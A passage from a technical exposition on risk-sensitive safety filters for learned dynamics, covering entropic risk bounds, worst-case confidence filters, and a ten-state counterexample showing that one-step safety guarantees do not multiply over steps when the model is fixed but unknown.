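This requires a new model to be drawn independently at every step, so that each transition follows the average probabilities regardless of earlier transitions. The result can fail over more than one step if the model stays fixed, as with a car whose weak brakes stay weak. Hau and colleagues leave fixed models to future work. The next-state condition of Lederer and colleagues avoids this problem within a single step because it involves only one transition.

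The experiments used three standard planning problems and scored each policy by the EVaR of its total cost at the 1% level. Lower scores are better, and negative ones are gains.

| What the method minimises | River swim | Pest population | Inventory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EVaR over noise and models | −50 | 7,020 | −294 |
| Entropic risk over models, mean over noise | −45 | 8,628 | −290 |
| CVaR over models, mean over noise | −34 | 8,714 | −280 |
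| CVaR over noise, using the average model | −23 | 7,238 | −290 |
| Mean over both | −7 | 7,259 | −287 |

The risk-neutral method did worst in the river problem, where a small uncertainty about the model has a large effect. In the population problem, the uncertainty is large but makes little difference, and the methods that were averse only to model uncertainty were too cautious. The joint method did best on all three problems, but it had an advantage because it optimised the measure used for scoring. The tests also drew new models at each step, so they do not show how the method performs with a fixed but unknown system.

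### The penalty for changing the probabilities

The second definition of entropic risk, with an opponent who makes the probabilities more pessimistic, shows how much protection it gives against a wrong F. The relative entropy in that definition is also called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions over a list of outcomes i, it is

KL(Q‖P) = the sum over i of Q(i) log(Q(i)/P(i))

To prove that R_β[C] is the largest value of E_Q[C] − KL(Q‖P)/β over all Q, let Q* be the distribution P reweighted by the exponential of the cost, so that Q*(i) = P(i) exp(β(C(i) − R_β[C])). Substituting this into the definition of KL gives, for every Q with a finite KL(Q‖P),

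E_Q[C] − KL(Q‖P)/β = R_β[C] − KL(Q‖Q*)/β

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is R_β[C] and Q* attains it. Q* is the reweighted distribution under which the chance of a crash rose from 1% to 60% at β = 0.05.

In the joint design, P is the distribution of the next state after averaging over noise and models, so the opponent can make both gusts and bad brakes more likely. With model-only risk, the opponent can change the probabilities of the models but not the noise within each model.

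Rearranging the formula gives a bound that holds for any true distribution Q:

E_Q[C] ≤ R_β[C] + KL(Q‖P)/β

If the filter keeps R_β[V(x⁺)] at or below 5.4 with β = 1, and the true distribution has a KL divergence of 0.1 from the predicted one, the true mean of V(x⁺) is at most 5.5. A larger β reduces the effect of this model error if the filter can still meet the same cap.

### Worst-case filters over a confidence set

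Curi and colleagues' earlier filter uses a nominal prediction μ(x, u) and an uncertainty σ(x, u). It considers every model within a fixed multiple of σ around μ, without needing probabilities for individual models. Curi and colleagues assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ_f, the true dynamics lie within this band for all states and actions at once.

An imagined opponent then chooses a number between −1 and 1 for each component of the next state, which sets where the prediction falls between the bottom and top of the band. The opponent acts during training, so V is already the cost under the worst model, and it acts again when the filter checks an action.

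| | Entropic filter | Worst-case filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumes | A correct distribution over models, and a known noise distribution | A band that contains the true dynamics with probability at least 1 − δ_f, and a known noise distribution |
| Computes | An average of exp(βV) over models and noise | The largest expected V over all models in the band |
| Guarantees | One-step δ-safety, averaged over F | Safety for K steps, except with a probability that combines δ_f and the effect of noise |

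Entropic risk and the worst-case cost over a confidence set treat unlikely models differently. Suppose a car with bad brakes is certain to crash, at a cost of 100, and any other car has a cost of 0. If F gives the car with bad brakes a probability of 1%, a confidence set with 95% probability may leave it out, and the worst-case cost is then 0. If its probability is 10%, the set has to include it, and the worst-case cost is 100. At β = 0.05, the entropic risk is 18.1 in the first case and 55.1 in the second.

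In return, the worst-case guarantee is easier to interpret over many steps. If the band misses the true dynamics with probability 1%, and noise causes a failure within K steps with probability at most 2% when the band is right, the total probability of failure within K steps is at most 2.98%. The 1% is counted only once, however many steps the system takes. The guarantee also requires V to fall on average under the worst model, and a wide band can make this impossible.

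As β grows, the entropic condition approaches a worst-case condition, which is stricter than Curi and colleagues' filter because the filter still averages over noise. If F is normally distributed, every model is possible, so the worst case includes model errors of any size, whereas a confidence band includes only errors up to a finite size.

The band also has to contain the true dynamics, which is difficult to establish for neural networks. Curi and colleagues used an ensemble of five networks in their simulations and saw no violations. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the band contained the true dynamics everywhere.

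### What remains if F is wrong

The bound on the true mean does not directly limit the true probability of failure. To obtain such a limit, let A be the event of failure, with probability P(A) according to the model. Apply the same inequality to a cost that is 1 if A happens and 0 otherwise, with β = log(1/P(A)). Then exp(β) = 1/P(A), so

E_P[exp(βC)] = (1 − P(A)) + P(A) × (1/P(A)) = 2 − P(A)

This is at most 2, so R_β[C] is at most (log 2)/β. The mean of C under Q is Q(A), and therefore

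Q(A) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + log 2) / log(1/P(A))

For P(A) = 0.01 and KL = 0.1, the bound is 0.793/4.605, or about 0.17. When the predicted failure rate is 1%, the bound therefore guarantees only that the true rate is at most about 17%.

Part of this increase comes from the log 2, which keeps the formula simple but makes the bound 15% even when the model is perfect. The exact limit comes from applying the definition of KL to two outcomes, failure and no failure, and solving numerically for the largest Q(A).

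| KL | Simple bound, P(A) = 1% | Exact limit, P(A) = 1% | Simple bound, P(A) = 0.01% | Exact limit, P(A) = 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15% | 1% | 7.5% | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 2.7% | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 8% | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 37% | 36% | 18% | 16% |

With a KL of 0.1, cutting the predicted failure rate by a factor of 100 lowers the exact limit only from 8% to 2.3%. A very small δ therefore means little unless F is extremely accurate. Raising β or lowering ξ improves the number the theorem gives but does not make F more accurate.

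A KL of 0.1 is not a large error. For a normal prediction with the right spread, it corresponds to a mean that is off by 0.45 standard deviations. That error would raise a tail probability from 1% to about 3%, so the 8% limit is a worst case. But KL adds up across independent components of the state. If a drone's state has 12 such components and the prediction for each has a KL of 0.1, the total is 1.2, and the exact upper limit on a risk predicted to be 1% is about 41%.

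If something with zero probability under the model can happen, KL is infinite and the bound gives no protection. For example, if F covers only uncertainty about a robot's mass, and the robot has no other source of randomness, a jammed joint can lead to a next state with zero predicted probability.

Even a correct F may be far from the system at hand. If one car in a hundred has bad brakes, a 1% probability of failure is right for a car picked at random, but the car with bad brakes may be certain to fail. In that case, the KL divergence between that car's behaviour and the average prediction is log(100), or about 4.6, and the bound exceeds 1. The entropic guarantee therefore applies to the average over F, not to each individual car.

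The designer can't compute the KL divergence either, because the true distribution is unknown. Testing on new data can show which of two models predicts better, but the difference in their performance doesn't measure how far the better one is from the true distribution.

### How accurate learned models are

Recent work suggests that an ensemble's errors depend strongly on the system's state. In an illustration by Frauenknecht and colleagues, an ensemble was accurate near its training data and less accurate farther from it. Disagreement between the networks followed roughly the same pattern, so it was a useful warning sign of error.

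Disagreement between the networks in an ensemble is less reliable as a probability. Standard ensemble simulation picks a random network at each step, much as *RASR* redraws its model. On a simple random walk, this clearly overestimated how random the system was, because it counted uncertainty about the model as additional noise. An entropic constraint would then be stricter than necessary. It could also be too loose, because the networks can agree on the same wrong prediction.

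Optimisation makes such mistakes more harmful. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe how a learning agent exploits inaccuracies in its model and finds behaviour that works well in simulation but poorly in reality. A safety filter also searches over actions, so it can select one because the model underestimates its risk. A model that is well calibrated on average may therefore be badly calibrated for the actions the filter selects.

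One remedy is to stay where the model is reliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) splits the predicted variance into noise and disagreement between the networks. Its filter, UPSi, plans several steps ahead and requires noise's share of the variance to stay above a threshold. For the five networks that disagreed about the car's speed, noise's share is roughly 0.5/1.3, or 38%.

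UPSi's safety proof assumes that, inside the model's reliable region, the networks have no bias and never underestimate the noise. In a cart-and-pole test, 100,000 simulated runs stayed within the predicted range. The test assumed that the noise bound and the smoothness of the dynamics were known and that the model was in its reliable region.

The researchers then compared a simplified version of UPSi with an earlier ensemble-based filter that had no such check. Simplified UPSi had fewer violations on the pendulum, cart-pole and drone tasks, and the improvement was larger on the last two. They attribute this to the earlier filter's lack of protection against model exploitation, which matters more when the state has more dimensions. UPSi's formal guarantee doesn't hold for the simplified version, so the results support the check more than the proof.

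*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* also trains its filter to avoid uncertain regions, and cut failures during training by at least two orders of magnitude compared with the other methods tested. On a cart-pole task, it had at most one failure in each of ten runs. According to the paper, safety carries over to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate throughout the region treated as certain.

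These filters don't use entropic risk, but an entropic filter could apply the same check as a second condition on each action. The check would limit the filter to regions where F is more likely to be accurate, but the filter would intervene more often early in training, when little data is available. The check could also leave the filter without a permissible action, unless the backup policy meets the new condition too.

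## From one safe step to a safe trajectory

One-step δ-safety covers a single decision, but a controller that acts every tenth of a second makes 36,000 decisions in an hour. Whether the guarantee extends to a whole run depends on the source of the uncertainty. It weakens gradually when the dynamics are known and fresh noise enters at every step, but it can be worthless after the first step when the model is unknown and stays the same throughout the run.

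### Compounding with known dynamics

Suppose the designer knows the dynamics, and the noise at each step is independent of everything earlier. If the system is in the set S now, it is still there after the next step with probability at least 1 − δ, however it reached its present state. The probabilities therefore multiply:

P(x₁, …, x_K are all in S) ≥ (1 − δ)^K

The table gives this bound for ten seconds and for an hour of driving. The last column shows how large β times the gap between the two thresholds must be to give each δ.

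| δ per step | 100 steps | 36,000 steps | β(ξ̄ − ξ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 36.6% | practically 0 | 4.6 |
| 0.0001 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.2 |
| 0.00000028 | 99.997% | 99.0% | 15.1 |

A 1% risk per step is therefore far too high for most purposes. The last column grows slowly with run length, but there is a limit to how long a run can be covered. V is never negative, so ξ cannot go below zero and δ cannot go below exp(−βξ̄). With ξ̄ = 10 and β = 1, the smallest possible δ is 0.000045, and the bound drops below 99% after 221 steps, or about 22 seconds.

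Over an infinite horizon, the bound falls to zero for every fixed δ above zero, as Lederer and colleagues acknowledge. If the noise is unbounded, the true probability of staying safe usually falls to zero too. Curi and colleagues describe a system whose next state is pure Gaussian noise. If the safe set extends three standard deviations either side of zero, the system leaves it with probability 0.27% at each step and survives 1,000 steps with probability 6.7%. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) describes a case where even the best action carries at least a 30% chance of failure per step, which leaves at most a 2.8% chance of lasting ten steps. If the noise is bounded, a system may be able to stay in the set forever, and the bound then falls to zero only because of how it is calculated.

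The product can also be too pessimistic over a finite run, because it treats every step as starting from the worst state in the set. Curi and colleagues divide the set into nested layers according to V. Their condition makes V fall on average, so the system tends to move to inner layers, where it is less likely to leave the set in one step. They bound the probabilities of moving between layers and combine these bounds over K steps. Cosner and colleagues instead use Ville's inequality, which limits the chance that a nonnegative quantity ever crosses a given level, provided it does not rise on average.

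### Ten models and ten states

The product rule fails when the model is unknown but fixed. A small example, which is easy to check by hand, shows how badly.

The system has ten safe states, numbered 1 to 10, and one unsafe state that it can never leave. Ten models, also numbered 1 to 10, are equally likely. Model 7 sends state 7 to the unsafe state and all other safe states to state 7. The other models work the same way with their own numbers. There is no noise, and the controller's actions have no effect.

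Suppose the system starts in state 3. It fails on the first step only if model 3 is the true one, which has probability 0.1. Every other starting state has the same probability of failure on the first step, so the system is one-step δ-safe on the ten states with δ = 0.1. But if model 7 is true, the first step leads to state 7 and the second to the unsafe state. No run survives two steps, whichever model is true, even though the product rule gives a survival probability of at least 0.9², or 81%.

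The entropic condition does not detect the problem. Let the cost be 1 in the unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9.

- In the unsafe state, V = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.
- In each safe state, failure comes after one step with probability 0.1 and after two steps otherwise, so V = 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 8.19.
- An outer limit of ξ̄ = 9.9 therefore separates the safe states from the unsafe one.
- At β = 1, the entropic risk of the next value is log(0.1 × e¹⁰ + 0.9 × e^8.19), or about 8.603, from every safe state.

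The one-step condition therefore holds with ξ = 8.61, and Proposition 1 gives δ = exp(8.61 − 9.9), or about 0.275. This correctly bounds the one-step probability, which is 0.1. The error comes only from raising 1 − δ to a power.

| Value of δ | Product rule for two steps | Actual survival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.275 (certified at β = 1) | at least 53% | 0 |
| 0.14 (certified at the best β, about 2.8) | at least 74% | 0 |
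| 0.1 (exact) | at least 81% | 0 |

A smaller δ does not protect against this. With 10,000 states and 10,000 models built in the same way, the one-step probability of failure is 0.0001. At β = 6.4 the entropic condition certifies a δ of about 0.0002, and the product rule then gives a 99.96% probability of surviving two steps, when the actual probability is still zero.

### Why the probabilities do not multiply

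The state contains information about the model. A move from state 3 to state 7 rules out every model except model 7, which raises the probability of failure at the next step from 0.1 to 1. The one-step guarantee averages over all ten models at a state chosen in advance, but the system reached state 7 because the true model is model 7, which is also the model that makes state 7 dangerous.

Adding the one-step probabilities instead of multiplying them does not help either, because the resulting bound of 0.2 on the probability of failure over two steps relies on the same average over models.

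A fixed model can also make the product rule too pessimistic. If the only danger is a 1% chance of bad brakes, 99% of cars survive a hundred stops, compared with 36.6% under the rule. Here the same 1% of models are dangerous at every stop, whereas in the ten-state example each state has a different dangerous model, and together those models cover all the possibilities.

Real systems can behave a little like the ten-state example. A car whose steering pulls to the left by an unknown amount drifts towards the left kerb, where a pull to the left is most dangerous. Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, study a simple system of this kind:

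x_{k+1} = 0.95x_k + θ + w_k

Here w_k is noise drawn anew at each step, with standard deviation 1, and θ is an unknown offset. The simulation held θ constant in 20,000 runs and redrew it at every step in another 20,000. Redrawing θ gave a much narrower spread of trajectories, although the two versions are identical for a single step.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate. If θ also has a standard deviation of 1 and the system starts at 0, the standard deviation after ten steps is 8.4 with a constant θ and 3.6 with a redrawn one. The probability of being more than 10 away from the start is then 24% in the first case and 0.6% in the second. (Frauenknecht and colleagues found that redrawing exaggerated the randomness of a random walk, but they were comparing it with the true system's noise alone.)

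Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022) show in *The Past Does Matter* that earlier methods for predicting trajectories made the common mistake of treating successive states as independent. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020) gives the example of a payload whose mass stays fixed during an episode, and notes that a safety guarantee has to account for the resulting correlations.

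### The published K-step claims

In their 2023 conference paper, Lederer and colleagues claim that one-step δ-safety immediately implies the bound (1 − δ)^K, although they assume that the dynamics are unknown. The 2025 journal version repeats this claim and applies it to Proposition 1, concluding that a system starting in the inner set remains in the outer set for K steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^K. The ten-state example satisfies the conditions of Proposition 1 and starts in the inner set, since 8.19 is below 8.61, but it violates this bound.

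Either of two assumptions would make the claim true. The first is that a new model is drawn at every step. The ten-state system would then survive two steps with probability 81%, but for a robot this would mean that its body mass changes ten times a second. The second is that one-step δ-safety holds under each model separately. The one-step safety probabilities would then multiply under whichever model is true. Proposition 1 does not establish per-model safety, because it averages over F. In the example, model 7 is certain to fail from state 7.

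In their paper on groups of robots, Lederer and colleagues give a more detailed formula. With h = ξ̄ − V and the condition −R_β[−h(x⁺)] ≥ αh(x) + ε, the stated probability of failure within K steps is at most

δ = 1 − (1 − exp(−β(αh(x₀) + ε))) × (1 − exp(−βε))^(K−1)

The first factor uses the known starting state x₀, which may be well inside the set. The later factors assume only that h is at least zero, which is the worst case. With α = 0 and ε = ξ̄ − ξ, the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − δ₁)^K, where δ₁ is the one-step bound from Proposition 1.

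The proof chains one-step probabilities, so the formula has the same flaw. With α = 0, ε = 1.29 and β = 1, the ten-state system meets the condition, and the formula gives a failure probability of at most 47% over two steps. Both of the paper's simulations draw an unknown parameter θ once per run, which is the case the proof does not cover.

The simulations set ε = 0, so the formula gives no guarantee beyond the first step. When K is 2 or more, its second factor is zero and δ = 1. The guarantee for the first step is also weak. In one experiment with β = 1, α = 0.1 and an outer limit of 5, h cannot exceed 5, so the bound on the probability of failure at the first step is at least exp(−0.5), or about 61%.

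### The Bellman equation fails too

The Bellman equation for a safety value function that averages over fixed models can fail for the same reason. In the ten-state example, V is 8.19 in every safe state. The equation says that this should equal the discounted average of the next value:

0.9 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 8.19) = 7.53

The two sides differ because the next state's V still averages over all ten models. Once the system has moved to state 7, failure is one step away, so the correct value there is 9. Using 9 in place of 8.19 makes the two sides equal: 0.9 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 9) = 8.19.

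*Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which the averaged equation does hold for finite numbers of states and actions. Learning about transitions from one state must not change the designer's beliefs about transitions from any other, and no run may visit the same state twice. The value averaged over models then equals the value under the average model. In the ten-state example, the average model gives a value of only 4.74, because it allows the system to survive for many steps.

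The second condition is mild, since a designer can make every visit distinct by including time in the state. The first is much more demanding, because it holds for a table that stores separate probabilities for each state but not for a model that generalises across states. For example, if one unknown mass affects the motion in every state, learning about it in one state changes the predictions for all of them.

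This matters for Theorem 1 because its proof uses the Bellman equation to bound the average next value. In the ten-state example, the equation gives 8.19/0.9 = 9.1, which is a safe error because it overestimates the true average of 8.37.

The error can also go the other way. In a modified example, model 7 sends a new starting state to state 7, keeps the system safely there, and sends the other nine numbered states to the unsafe state. The other models follow the same pattern, each with its own state. Every run from the starting state is safe, so V is 0 there. But each numbered state leads to the unsafe state under nine of the ten models, so its V is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The Bellman equation implies an average next value of 0, but the true average is 8.1. Theorem 1 therefore needs a further assumption when F is a distribution over fixed models, such as that a new model is drawn at each step.

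### Bounding all states at once

Proposition 3 of the 2025 journal paper does cover a fixed model. It applies to disturbances, random or chosen by an adversary, of at most a known size ω̄. It bounds the probability that the true model sends any state in the set outside it.

The entropic condition is R_β[V(f(x, π(x), 0))] ≤ ξ for every x in the outer set, where π is the policy and the risk is over models only. L_V and L_f again limit how fast V changes with the state and the next state with the disturbance, and L_x is the most that the next state can shift per unit of shift in the present state. The margin left after allowing for the worst disturbance is

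Δξ = ξ̄ − ξ − L_V L_f ω̄

The proof then has three steps.

1. **Cover the set with a grid.** Choose points so that every state in the outer set is within a distance τ of one of them. The covering number N(τ) is the number of points this takes.
2. **Bound the failures at the grid points.** The Chernoff step limits the probability that the true model produces too high a next value at a given point. Adding these limits gives a bound on the probability that this happens at any of the N(τ) points.
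3. **Extend the bound to the states in between.** Moving from a grid point to a state within τ of it changes the next value by at most L_V L_x τ. If the next values at the grid points are low enough to absorb this change, every state in the set is covered.

The designer uses a fraction η of the margin for the distances between grid points and the rest for the Chernoff step. The best choice of η gives

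δ = the smallest value, over η between 0 and 1, of N(ηΔξ/(L_V L_x)) × exp(−β(1 − η)Δξ)

If δ is below 1, the system stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

The probability bound does not depend on the number of steps, because the only random event is the single draw of the model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system under the true model cannot leave the set from any state in it, under any permitted disturbance. This guarantee therefore holds whichever states the system visits, even though the model influences which ones it visits.

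The ten-state example shows the method working correctly. Each state has a failure probability of 0.1, so the sum is 1 and there is no guarantee. With 10,000 states and a failure probability of 0.0001 each, the sum is again 1.

### The price of the covering number

For a state with d components, Lederer and colleagues use the bound

N(τ) = (√d × D / (2τ))^d

where D is the largest distance between two states in the set. The number of grid points therefore grows exponentially with the dimension. Suppose that Δξ = 4, D = 10 and L_V L_x = 4. For one-step safety with δ = 1%, β = 1.15 is enough. The table shows what the same 1% requires when it has to cover all states and all time.

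| State dimension | Grid points | Required β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2,600 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 16 million | 6.3 |
| 12 | about 10²⁴ | 18.1 |

The required β grows much more slowly than the number of points, because the exponential offsets the covering number. The points exist only in the proof, so nobody has to visit them one by one. But a β of 18 brings the entropic risk much closer to the worst case over all models, which may make the condition impossible to meet with the same thresholds. Keeping β at 1.15 would give a δ of 63% in one dimension and no guarantee in two dimensions.

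The sum over grid points is often much larger than the true probability of failure. If 1% of cars have bad brakes that fail in every state, the true probability is 1%, but the sum counts that 1% again at every grid point. Lederer and colleagues attribute the extra caution to the stronger form of safety. They also say the result works best for small disturbances and nearly linear dynamics, because a single limit on the rate of change can be far too high for most of the set.

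That limit has to hold for every model in F, or the designer must add the probability that it does not. It also has to hold with the filter running. A filter may steer left around a lorry from one position and right from a position a centimetre away, so the next state can jump even if the backup policy is smooth. Covering states and actions together could remedy this, but it increases the dimension.

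Theorem 3 of the same paper gives conditions under which a trained backup policy satisfies Proposition 3, but they are extremely strict. They limit υ, the average distance between a model's prediction and the mean prediction, after multiplying it by the covering number raised to a power. With the earlier values γ = 0.9, θ₁ = 5, θ₂ = θ₃ = 1 and θ₄ = 0, ĉ = 4, a one-dimensional state, and D and L_V L_x as above, the exponent at the best η is about 40. υ then has to be smaller than 10⁻¹²⁰, and no model learned from data is that certain. A designer would therefore have to check the condition of Proposition 3 directly for the trained policy.

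### Other ways to handle a fixed model

Curi and colleagues' worst-case filter avoids the problem in a similar way, because its confidence band covers all states and actions at once. Unlike Proposition 3, the filter also allows unbounded noise over a finite number of steps.

Another approach is to draw complete models from F and keep each one fixed for the whole simulated run. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, calculate how many draws are enough for at least one to be within a distance ε of the true dynamics everywhere, with probability at least 1 − δ. If a single draw is that close with probability at least p, the number is

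N = log(δ/2) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 1%, this gives about 780 draws when p = exp(−5) and about 117,000 when p = exp(−10). The controller then plans actions that are safe under all the sampled models, with an allowance for ε and for bounded noise. As the system runs, the controller discards models that the observed states rule out. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the same idea and acknowledges that the required number of samples can be large.

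Prajapat and colleagues require only that the true dynamics be smooth in a sense set by the kernel, with a known bound, and not that they be a random draw from F. Their method also avoids the excessive caution of controllers that assume the worst model afresh at every step. Those controllers are safe, but they plan as if the dynamics could change between steps, like a car that pulls left one second and right the next.

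A designer could also keep the entropic filter and update F after every step. The one-step guarantee would then account for everything observed so far, and the product rule would hold as long as the filter could find a permissible action. In the ten-state example, the updated F would put all its weight on model 7 once the system reached state 7, and the filter would correctly detect that no action could prevent failure. That detection would come one step too late, so updating alone cannot guarantee a safe run in advance.

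A planner can anticipate these updates by simulating them. Hewing and colleagues draw a first step from the Gaussian process, treat the result as if it were data, and draw the next step from the updated model. This reproduces the correct distribution of trajectories, but computation time grows with the cube of the number of steps. A faster approximation builds each sampled model from a limited number of simple functions, so computation time grows only in proportion to the number of steps. In their examples, ten such functions gave almost the same results as the exact method. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), a review, warns that sampling whole trajectories becomes difficult over long horizons.

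## Limiting the risk of a whole trajectory

A designer can avoid chaining one-step guarantees by constraining the whole run at once. For an episode of H steps, the total cost is

C = c(x₀) + c(x₁) + … + c(x_{H−1})

and the trajectory constraint is R_β[C] ≤ d, where d is the budget for the episode. By the Chernoff step, the total reaches L with probability at most exp(β(d − L)). With β = 0.05 and d = 18.1, for example, a total of 200 has a probability of at most about 0.01%.

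This bound covers the whole episode, so it doesn't require multiplying one-step probabilities. A fixed but unknown model causes no error as long as the model stays the same throughout each run in the average. In the ten-state example, every run fails within two steps. If the unsafe state has a cost of 1, the total cost over those steps is at least 1 whichever model is true, so a budget below 1 correctly rules the system out.

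### Encoding forbidden states in the cost

The constraint limits only the total cost over a trajectory, so it prevents entry into a forbidden state only if the cost of entry is high enough. If touching a parked lorry has a cost of 5 and the budget is 10, a car can touch one lorry on every trip and still satisfy the constraint.

One remedy is to end the episode at the first failure, with a cost of M, and to charge nothing for anything else. The total is then either 0 or M, and the constraint is equivalent to

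P(failure) ≤ (exp(βd) − 1) / (exp(βM) − 1)

With M = 100, β = 0.05 and d = 18.1, the right-hand side is 1%. The entropic constraint is then just a limit on the probability of failure, and any β works if the designer adjusts d to match.

If the episode continues after a failure, the designer can assign a cost of 1 to each unsafe step. The same formula with M = 1 still gives an upper bound, because any run that enters the unsafe region has a total cost of at least 1. At β = 1 and d = 0.1, the bound is 6.1%, compared with 41% from the Chernoff step. But this cost penalises long visits heavily. If 1% of runs enter the unsafe region and stay for ten steps, the entropic risk is 5.4, far above the budget of 0.1. This penalty suits a reactor, where ten minutes of overheating is much worse than one, but it is too strict if only the first entry matters.

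### The exponential Bellman recursion

For a given policy, let U_t(x) be the entropic risk of the cost still to come from state x at step t. The exponential of a sum is a product, so if the dynamics are known, a program can compute this risk backwards from the end of the episode:

exp(βU_t(x)) = exp(βc(x)) × E[exp(βU_{t+1}(x⁺))]

The recursion starts from U_H = 0. Taking logarithms gives U_t(x) = c(x) + R_β[U_{t+1}(x⁺)], which is the ordinary Bellman equation with the mean replaced by the entropic risk. The policy with the lowest risk takes the action that minimizes the right-hand side in each state. *Fixed-point equations solving Risk-sensitive MDP with constraint* (Singh and Kavitha, 2022) states the equivalent recursion for rewards.

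Suppose the road ahead of a car is dry with probability 90% and wet with probability 10%. The car never crashes on a dry road, but on a wet one it crashes with probability 10%, at a cost of 100. At β = 0.05, the risk from the wet state is 20 × log(0.9 + 0.1 × e⁵), or 55.1, and the risk from the dry state is 0. One step earlier, the risk is 20 × log(0.9 + 0.1 × exp(0.05 × 55.1)), or 18.1. Any other 1-in-100 chance of a cost of 100 has the same risk.

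If the model is unknown but fixed, the recursion fails for the same reason as the Bellman equation for V. The designer can instead run it separately under each model M, which gives a risk R_M for the episode, and then combine the results:

R_β[C] = (1/β) log E_F[exp(βR_M)]

This works for evaluating a given policy. Finding the best policy is harder because earlier states give information about the model, which a good policy would use.

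### Discounting makes late disasters look mild

Many reinforcement learning methods discount later costs, so that the cost at step t has weight γ^t. This also lowers the risk aversion. By the scaling rule, R_β[γX] = γR_{βγ}[X], so each time the recursion takes a discount factor outside the risk measure, β shrinks by the same factor. Hau and colleagues use this rule to derive a recursion for the discounted total. For costs, it is

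U_t(x) = c(x) + γ R_{βγ^{t+1}}[U_{t+1}(x⁺)]

The effective β at step t is βγ^t. With γ = 0.9, it falls to 12% of its original value after 20 steps. A 1-in-100 chance of a cost of 100 has an entropic risk of 18.1 if the cost would occur now, but only 0.17 if it would occur in 20 steps. That delay reduces the mean cost by a factor of eight and the entropic risk by a factor of more than a hundred. The constraint therefore treats late disasters almost as a risk-neutral constraint would.

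The best action in a given state can therefore change over time, even in an endless task. *Approximate Solutions To Constrained Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (2022) handles this by truncating the horizon and slightly adjusting the limits. The resulting policy varies with time at first and then stays the same. For a safety constraint, an undiscounted total over a finite episode is usually easier to justify.

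The recursive risk that Bahrami and colleagues study, also called nested risk, uses the same β at every step. Without discounting, this gives the risk of the total cost, but discounting makes it also depend on when the outcome becomes certain. The example in the table has a 1% probability of a crash at step 20 with a cost of 100, and uses γ = 0.9 and β = 0.05.

| When it becomes certain whether the car will crash | Risk of the discounted total | Nested risk |
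| --- | --- | --- |
| Step 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Step 20 | 0.17 | 2.2 |

The total cost has the same probability distribution in both rows. Hau and colleagues criticise nested measures for this dependence on the dynamics, which they consider hard to anticipate and interpret. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, agree that the risk of the total cost is often easier to interpret. But they warn that limiting it can let an agent enter high-risk states, while nested risk discourages entering them at every step.

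The wet road is an example of the problem they describe. A budget of 20 allows the trip, since its risk at the start is 18.1, but once the car is on the wet road the remaining risk is 55.1. Nested risk would not help, because without discounting it is also 18.1 at the start. A designer who objects to the wet road has to set a separate limit for later states. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, set such limits on the expected remaining cost. Each limit depends on the current state and must hold after every history that can occur. Finding even an approximately optimal policy that depends only on the state is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. They show that a policy that uses the history can earn more and can be computed efficiently, to within a small error in both the reward and the limits.

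### Adding a reward objective

The recursion finds the policy with the lowest risk, but a designer usually wants the highest expected reward among policies that stay within the budget. When the limit is on expected cost, the standard method is the penalty with a multiplier λ that Russel and colleagues also use. It gives a single reward per step, r − λc, which any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise.

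With an entropic constraint, the corresponding expression (the Lagrangian) is

E[total reward] − λ(R_β[C] − d)

Rewards add up over time, while the exponentials of the costs multiply, so the two cannot be combined into an equivalent reward for each step. *Online Learning in Risk Sensitive constrained MDP* (Ghosh and Moharrami, 2025) identifies this as the first obstacle to using the standard method.

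The second obstacle is that strong duality may fail. Maximising the Lagrangian for any fixed multiplier λ gives an upper bound on the best achievable reward. Strong duality means that the lowest of these bounds equals that reward, so the algorithm loses nothing by working with multipliers.

Suppose a car can take a safe route with no reward and no cost, or a reckless one with a reward of 100 and a certain cost of 100. At β = 0.05 and d = 18.1, the constraint allows the reckless route on 1% of trips, for an expected reward of 1. The Lagrangian's lowest upper bound on this reward is 18.1, at λ = 1. For every λ, the Lagrangian is highest when the car either never or always takes the reckless route, so no value of λ leads to taking it on 1% of trips.

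The logarithm causes this gap. Rewriting the constraint as E[exp(βC)] ≤ exp(βd) keeps the same set of feasible policies and makes the lowest bound 1, as it should be. But the new Lagrangian still combines a sum of rewards with the exponential of a sum of costs, so the first obstacle remains.

### Why the best policy may need memory

Ghosh and Moharrami give a small example in which every policy that depends only on the current state and time is suboptimal. Their example uses a utility g between 0 and 1. Setting c = 1 − g turns the utility into a cost, and a minimum utility of B over H steps becomes a budget of d = H − B. Their parameter α is −β here.

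In terms of cost, the example is equivalent to a two-stage delivery trip with a budget of 1.

1. In the first stage, traffic decides whether the car drives fast or slowly, with equal probability. Driving fast has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and driving slowly has neither.
2. In the second stage, the car chooses between fast and slow, with the same rewards and costs. The state at this point does not record what happened in the first stage.

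A car that remembers the first stage can drive fast in the second if it was slow in the first, and slowly otherwise. Its total cost is then always 1, so its entropic risk is 1 at every β, and its reward is also always 1.

A car without memory must use a fixed probability p of driving fast in the second stage. Its expected reward is 0.5 + p. The two costs are independent, so calculating the average exponential of their sum shows that the car stays within the budget if p ≤ 1/(1 + exp(β)).

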